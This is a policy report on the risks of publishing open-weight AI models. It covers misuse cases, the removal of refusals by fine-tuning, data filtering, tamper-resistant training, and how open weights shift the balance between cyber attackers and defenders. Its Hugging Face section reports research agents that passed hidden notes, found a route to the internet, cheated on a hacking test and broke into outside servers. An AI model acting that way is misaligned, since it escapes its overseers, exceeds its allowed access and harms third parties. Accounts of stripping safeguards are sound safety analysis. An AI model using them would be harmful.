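The participants in the laboratory used models from the middle of 2025. Every model of that time scores lower on Epoch's general index than Kimi K3, so the trial is now only a rough guide to how much help people might get from an open model. It could understate that help, since newer models may explain laboratory work better. On biology, the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models and reported that the model refused none of the risky tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier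 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. How long any model's refusals last once its weights are public is a separate problem.

Testers have not yet agreed on a method for these trials. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

### Documented misuse

The best-documented harm from open models is their use to generate child sexual abuse images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that more than 20,000 AI-generated images had been posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders mostly used open image models, which they could adapt and run privately. The marginal risk is clear because a company running a closed service could have refused their requests.

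Evidence about language models is weaker. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to Alibaba's open Qwen model to generate commands for stealing files. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. Such a group could easily write these simple commands itself, so Qwen probably added little. The malware also reached Qwen through a hosting service, which could have blocked its access.

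A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, a program that used gpt-oss to write parts of its attack. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. The team had shown that the idea worked, but nobody had used the program on a victim.

The most ambitious AI-assisted hacking campaign made public in 2025 used a closed model. Anthropic reported that November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its customers' accounts, but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own machine, so this case doesn't show that criminals prefer closed models. Counts of known cases will also understate the misuse of open models, though it is hard to say by how much.

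### What a few months would make downloadable

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no route that the designers deliberately left open. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both OpenAI models, broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

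The test conditions favoured the models because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave them a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on.

The protection in that last caveat lasts only while the models are closed. Anyone who downloaded an equally capable model could run it much as AISI did, with nothing to block its use in an attack. The test would still be easier than breaking into a well-run company, because it had no defenders, but many companies are not well run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

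GPT-6 Astra was available by September. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one could match it between January and April 2027. This projection rests on a short record, and the dates may well be too early. AISI cautioned in July that its figures were not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jumps closed models made that spring, and K3 then repeated only part of them. The jump to GPT-6 Astra was also large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

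The risk from open models can therefore grow even if they stay the same number of months behind the frontier. Suppose a government allows anyone to publish a model that is at least six months behind. In August 2025, this rule would have permitted models that could not complete a simulated attack on a small, badly defended network. By mid-2027, it could permit a model that breaks into a hardened network for $50.

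The added risk is also likely to rise in steps. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack. Several successive open models might make those people slightly faster without enabling anyone else to carry out the attack. Then a model can do the difficult part by itself, and 20,000 more people gain the ability. The next model might be better but add only a few hundred people, because almost everyone who wanted the ability already has it.

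That open language models have done fairly little harm since 2023 is therefore weak evidence about how much the next one will do. It shows that past releases stayed below the step, or that defenders coped, but not how far away the step is. For the same reason, a limit imposed just after the step would do little against that attack.

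## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

A developer could safely publish even a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards kept working on other people's computers, but most safeguards do not. Companies protect closed models with several layers, some of which are separate programs or staff decisions about customers.

| Safeguard | How it works | After the developer publishes the weights |
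|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The developer verifies customers and cuts off those who misuse the service | Gone for anyone running a private copy |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for signs of misuse across many requests | Gone, except where a hosting company does it |
| Outside filters | A second program screens requests and answers | The developer can publish the filter too, but users can leave it off |
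| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Still in the weights, but others can train them away |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | Still missing, unless someone teaches it to the model |

Trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge are the only safeguards contained in the weights, so they are the only ones that every downloader receives. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to assess the whole range of modified versions that other people might make, as well as the model they publish.

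### How long trained refusals last

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the company's own refusals and filters similarly.

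*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open-weight models still refuse harmful requests after being tampered with. The researchers modified 21 models in several ways each. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five had extra defences against tampering. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (full, specific help). The researchers counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its general abilities is little use to a criminal. All 21 models had a version that met this condition and scored above 0.74. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where those with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

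Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a model on its own records and never learn that the model had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. The filter searched every training document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the text was really about the dangerous subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed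 every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted attempts to teach them the removed material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training lasted.

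*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the effects of filtering with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text is the main obstacle. The harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuine weapons material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering is therefore unlikely to stop a government, though it may stop an amateur.

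Later work has tried to make the method more precise or more durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases, so that a farming article that mentions a disease would lose only the medical part. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine. They filtered out whole documents, then adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text.

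Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on a different kind of model, which learns from protein sequences and helps biologists predict the effects of mutations. They left viral proteins out of the training data.

| Work | What the researchers removed | Largest model | Effort needed to restore it | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Over 10 times the fine-tuning that defeated safeguards added after training | None observed in unrelated subjects |
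| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | 1.8 billion | About 13 times as much fine-tuning as after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model | Slightly worse at biology |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents, with active suppression | 1 billion | About 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone | Somewhat worse at biology, little change elsewhere |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Under $80 of computing | Almost none on other proteins |

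The multiples in the table make the protection sound stronger than it is. Glarou and Jaggi's twentyfold improvement raised the amount of text needed to undo the safeguard from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, or perhaps fifteen to twenty novels. The trend is more encouraging than the total, because the improvement from suppression grew with model size, from only threefold in their smallest model. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

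The protein result is the most worrying, because the missing data is mostly public and an attacker would not have to create it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. They found one reason for optimism about controlling data, which is that a model that had never seen a family of viruses did not become good at predicting that family's proteins by learning from other families.

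Commercial models provide less evidence. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI's own researchers found the filtering ineffective. Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders cannot tell why filtering failed for gpt-oss but worked in *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the large companies "are incredibly secretive".

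Filtering also has to happen before training. If a developer discovers a gap in the filter after an expensive training run, it may have to choose between retraining the model and releasing it as is.

### Training a model to resist tampering

It would be much more convenient to protect an existing model, which tamper-resistant training tries to do in several ways. One is to simulate attacks on the model and train it to keep refusing harmful requests, or to remain unable to provide dangerous information, despite those attacks.

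Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers test the best ones, they last only several hundred, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how earlier researchers overturned favourable results for two defences just by repeating the attack with a different random starting point or different training data. The study extended the tests to six defences and found that their protection eroded as training continued. The attacker decides when to stop, so a defence that holds for a fixed number of steps may only delay the attack.

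Hossain and colleagues added seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. No defence reliably withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. They also tested a model that its creators had protected with TAR, a well-known method. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's score on the general test fell from about 45% to 18%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

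These defences may be better at preventing accidents. In the same tests, one of them cut the average harmfulness score after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. That reduction would help the hospital, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe to publish.

### Storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part

AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to let a model learn dangerous material in a form that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, GRAM, which adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects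 in the module.

A developer could keep the complete model for vetted customers and publish a version without the modules. To do the same with filtering, the developer would have to train two models, which would be extremely expensive for frontier models.

The team trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They then repeated the virology test at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size, and general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

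GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data, which is closer to real conditions. On the removed subjects, the filtered model was as good as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the GRAM model was only as good as one that had completed 60%.

Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, a much weaker tampering test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 600 times as many. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, but the researchers acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover some of the knowledge.

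Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with them. Their summary adds that larger models remain better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. A frontier model could therefore be much worse at virology than it would otherwise have been and still contain too much knowledge of it.

Nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale or on a model that has been trained further to act as a chatbot. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Dario Amodei called the research "promising" in Anthropic's July statement, which is as strong a claim as the results so far support.

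### Why the methods suit biology better than hacking

Dangerous biology depends heavily on particular facts, such as which changes make a virus spread more easily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can filter out those documents and lose little else. They don't expect filtering to work for general tendencies like rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which require no special facts. For the same reason, filtering would probably do little about a misaligned model.

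Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills, since attackers and programmers both need to read unfamiliar code, understand how it uses memory and spot mistakes in it. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but a model that is very good at programming might work out much of what they contained. Removing its programming ability too would leave a model few people wanted. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem.

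The experiment with GRAM's cybersecurity module does not settle the question. The model learned cybersecurity from research papers, and the experiment shows only that deleting the module makes it worse at predicting such papers, not that it becomes worse at hacking. This is a serious gap, because the strongest evidence of dangerous ability in 2026 concerned hacking.

Search tools weaken filtering even in biology. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, although they had never learned the material. An extra defence that scrambles how a model processes a chosen subject stopped them from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

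The researchers reply that a person who can find the text with a search tool doesn't need the model. This is true of a simple fact, but less so of a technical paper that a novice would need help to understand. Filtering protects most when the information is hard to find, because the model can't look it up either.

### Whether openness helps people build safeguards

In the July letter, Nvidia and the other signatories argued that open-weight models let a broad community "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". The research in this section supports part of that claim:

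- Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models from several developers because they could download and modify all of them.
- They could also check other researchers' defences directly, because the inventors had published the weights of the protected models.
- Rathi and Radford labelled medical words with interpretability tools built for Google's open Gemma 2 9B model. Rathi works at Anthropic, so open weights helped even a closed developer.
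- O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to draw up their list of suspicious terms, and released their own models so that others could study what ignorance looks like inside a model.

Open weights have so far helped researchers find weak safeguards more than build strong ones. The most durable methods came from researchers who trained new models from scratch and relied on computing power and public training data at least as much as on anyone else's weights. Improving safeguards "over time" also has limited value, because the improvements don't reach copies that criminals already have.

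Access for vetted researchers could have replaced some of this. An auditor needs the weights to find out what a model can do after tampering, but a company can provide them privately before release. Google could also have let a few outsiders study Gemma on Google's computers.

Private access would have been a poor substitute for open weights in the repeated tests of tamper resistance. Those tests mattered because researchers could challenge a published claim without permission from the people who had made it. A company that controls access can refuse a critic, limit the experiments or forbid publication. To compare 21 models, researchers would also have needed a separate agreement with each developer, and a small university team might never have obtained them all.

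However, nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. The results are a good reason to keep small and medium-sized models open, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones. The best argument for publishing larger models is that safeguards might behave differently in them. Outsiders who download Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, can test how durable its refusals are. They cannot use it to test whether filtering works at that size, because that would require training another model as large without the dangerous material.

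## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

In their July letter, Nvidia and its co-signatories write that, because attackers use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, writes that it is "at least as likely" that broad access to powerful models helps attackers more.

Defenders could need strong models even if attackers gained more from the same release, so these claims conflict less than they seem to. Defenders could also get a comparable model through a closed service, so their need does not by itself justify publishing weights. Amodei doesn't predict that attackers will win, and wants testing before release to settle such questions. But testing can measure only what a model is able to do to a network, not how quickly the owners of real networks will repair them.

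### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, which began inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training research models it never meant to release. Copies of these models worked as separate agents, most of them without internet access. They could install software from an internal package store, where they began leaving each other notes. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in July did not realize its significance. The security team rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the notes, and the company restarted its hacking tests.

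The main test was ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in the site's software to take control of servers and copy some private data.

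The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they got their answers. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but they had read the test's public code and expected such a check.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged it. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role two days later.

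Hugging Face's staff first sent the logs to closed frontier models to find out what the agents had done. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

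### What one case can show

The case shows that a closed provider's safeguards can hinder a defender during an incident, and that a downloaded model is a workable backup. Hugging Face advises defenders to have one ready beforehand, but says this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a closed model might have done the same job, though staff would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

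Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence that defenders need "comparable capabilities". The model was months behind the frontier at hacking but was still good enough, probably because reading logs takes less skill than inventing attacks. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 under a limit that covered only stronger models.

The attack supports Amodei's worry. The models that broke in were closed, but they ran with reduced safeguards, much as a criminal could run an open model. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Someone running downloaded weights can leave out both the set-up and the monitoring. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable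 abilities soon.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The incident also lends some support to the letter's warning that closed systems "can be breached", since the agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

Fortune (2026) described the incident as the first significant autonomous AI hack, so there is no series of similar cases to compare it with. It also differed from most criminal attacks because the agents had a frontier laboratory's computing power and were looking for test answers rather than money.

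### What decides the balance in cyber security

Both attackers and defenders can use a model that finds security flaws. Defenders have some natural advantages, because they usually have the source code, can search it before release, and can protect every user with one fix, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

To benefit from searching for flaws first, defenders also have to fix them before attackers can use them. In a hypothetical example, a program has 100 serious flaws and a new model can find 80 of them. If the defenders run the model first and fix all 80, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. If they have fixed only ten when the attacker starts, the attacker can still find the other 70.

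Defenders can now find software flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of getting Claude Mythos Preview. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and the serious flaws Mythos found took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

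By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, or about 12%, had been patched. The real share is probably higher, since maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some of the reports may be false alarms. Companies repairing their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

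Patches only protect users who install them. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that the median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those already used in attacks, down from 38% a year earlier. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding, so AI did not cause the decline, but the surge has added to the work. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says the backlog has already forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

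Attackers are much quicker. Google's security company Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. The negative number means that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed. Adding Verizon's 43 days gives roughly seven weeks of exposure:

7 + 43 = 50 days

This figure is rough because it adds a mean to a median from a different sample. A better model could help defenders find the flaw before that first week. It would help less during the other six weeks, when organisations are testing and installing updates.

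In the short run, the evidence favours Amodei. Publishing a very strong model would help more attackers and defenders find flaws, while the people who fix them are already overloaded. The effect would be limited, though, because attackers got in through software flaws in only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. Stolen passwords and fraudulent phone calls work without a new flaw, although AI could make those easier too.

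The long run looks better for defenders. Anthropic itself expects models like Mythos to let developers catch bugs before their software ships. On hacking, the two sides therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the transition will be.

Price also matters, because a defender has to search all of its code, while an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw. Cheap open models help both criminals and volunteer projects that could not otherwise pay for a long search. Large software companies can already afford closed models, so they have the least to gain from the lower price.

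### Giving selected defenders a head start

A company that keeps a strong model closed can instead let chosen defenders use it before anyone else. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

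OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, admits a wider group, which OpenAI describes as qualified business customers and security practitioners who do authorised defensive work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists two levels of access, Blue for most defenders and Red above it. Security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can also build the models into their own products, an arrangement OpenAI expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A month later, the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026).

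| | Glasswing | Daybreak | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | About 200 organisations as of June 2026 | Approved companies and practitioners | Anyone with the hardware, or access to a host |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nobody, after release |
| Can the developer cut off an abuser? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can sensitive data stay in-house? | Not normally | Not normally | Yes |
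| Strength of the model | At the frontier when the project began | Near the frontier | Usually some months behind |

A small group can protect many people this way. If the company that makes a hospital's software finds and fixes a flaw, the hospital only needs to install the update. But a victim responding to a break-in needs a capable model that day. Even a company as prominent as Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the intrusion.

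Less prominent defenders, including small companies, local governments, volunteer maintainers and organisations in countries the programmes do not cover, have a harder time getting access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners, at most about a thousandth of that number. A company that vets its users has to decide, to some extent, which defenders get its tools. OpenAI had said it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but CyberScoop reported that at launch OpenAI reserved its most capable security model for specialised work under controlled conditions.

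Outsiders also have to trust the companies' accounts of how well the programmes work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check the details against its original record, but this doesn't help them judge the findings now.

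The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that restricted access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. Both points are probably right. The second matters less if the aim is to keep those capabilities from unsophisticated attackers, who are far more numerous.

Staged release could combine the two approaches. An average fix takes two weeks to write and a median of 43 days to install. The total of 57 days is well within the four to seven months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking. But half of organisations take longer than 43 days to install a fix, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which would have been long enough to write the average fix but would have left no time to install it.

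### Why biology may be different

Amodei's best example of an advantage for attackers is biological. In the statement Anthropic published, he worries that a strong enough model could soon turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares this with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

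Scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators did not authorise the first COVID-19 vaccine until that December, and making and delivering enough doses took much longer. A better model might speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick. Preparing for a new virus is also harder than preparing for a new hacking model, because defenders can find and repair a program's weaknesses before anyone attacks but cannot vaccinate people against a virus nobody has seen.

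One reply is that biological attacks are hard to carry out because they take laboratory skill, equipment and a lot of trial and error. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Novices in the laboratory trial also got no clear benefit from models from mid-2025. But a single successful attack could be catastrophic, and Amodei is worried about future models that could supply the expertise that attackers lack, whereas the cult had no AI.

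Another reply is that society can block attacks at other steps, whether or not the attacker used an open model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is not universal, and it needs updating as AI improves. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The suppliers patched their software, which then caught most of them.

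Governments can also protect people by testing sewage for new pathogens, stockpiling good masks and improving ventilation. These measures can help before a vaccine exists and are useful against natural outbreaks too, but governments have to pay for them in advance. Although the measures would reduce the damage from an attack, they would not make it helpful to publish a model that enables one.

Selective access also works better in biology than in cyber security. Almost every organisation has computers to defend, but far fewer people need a model's most dangerous biological abilities to develop vaccines or prepare for outbreaks. A company or government could realistically vet most of them. Vetting might still exclude some legitimate researchers, especially in poorer countries, but it would exclude far fewer defenders than a similar limit on hacking models. That is a reason to set a stricter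 capability threshold for biology.
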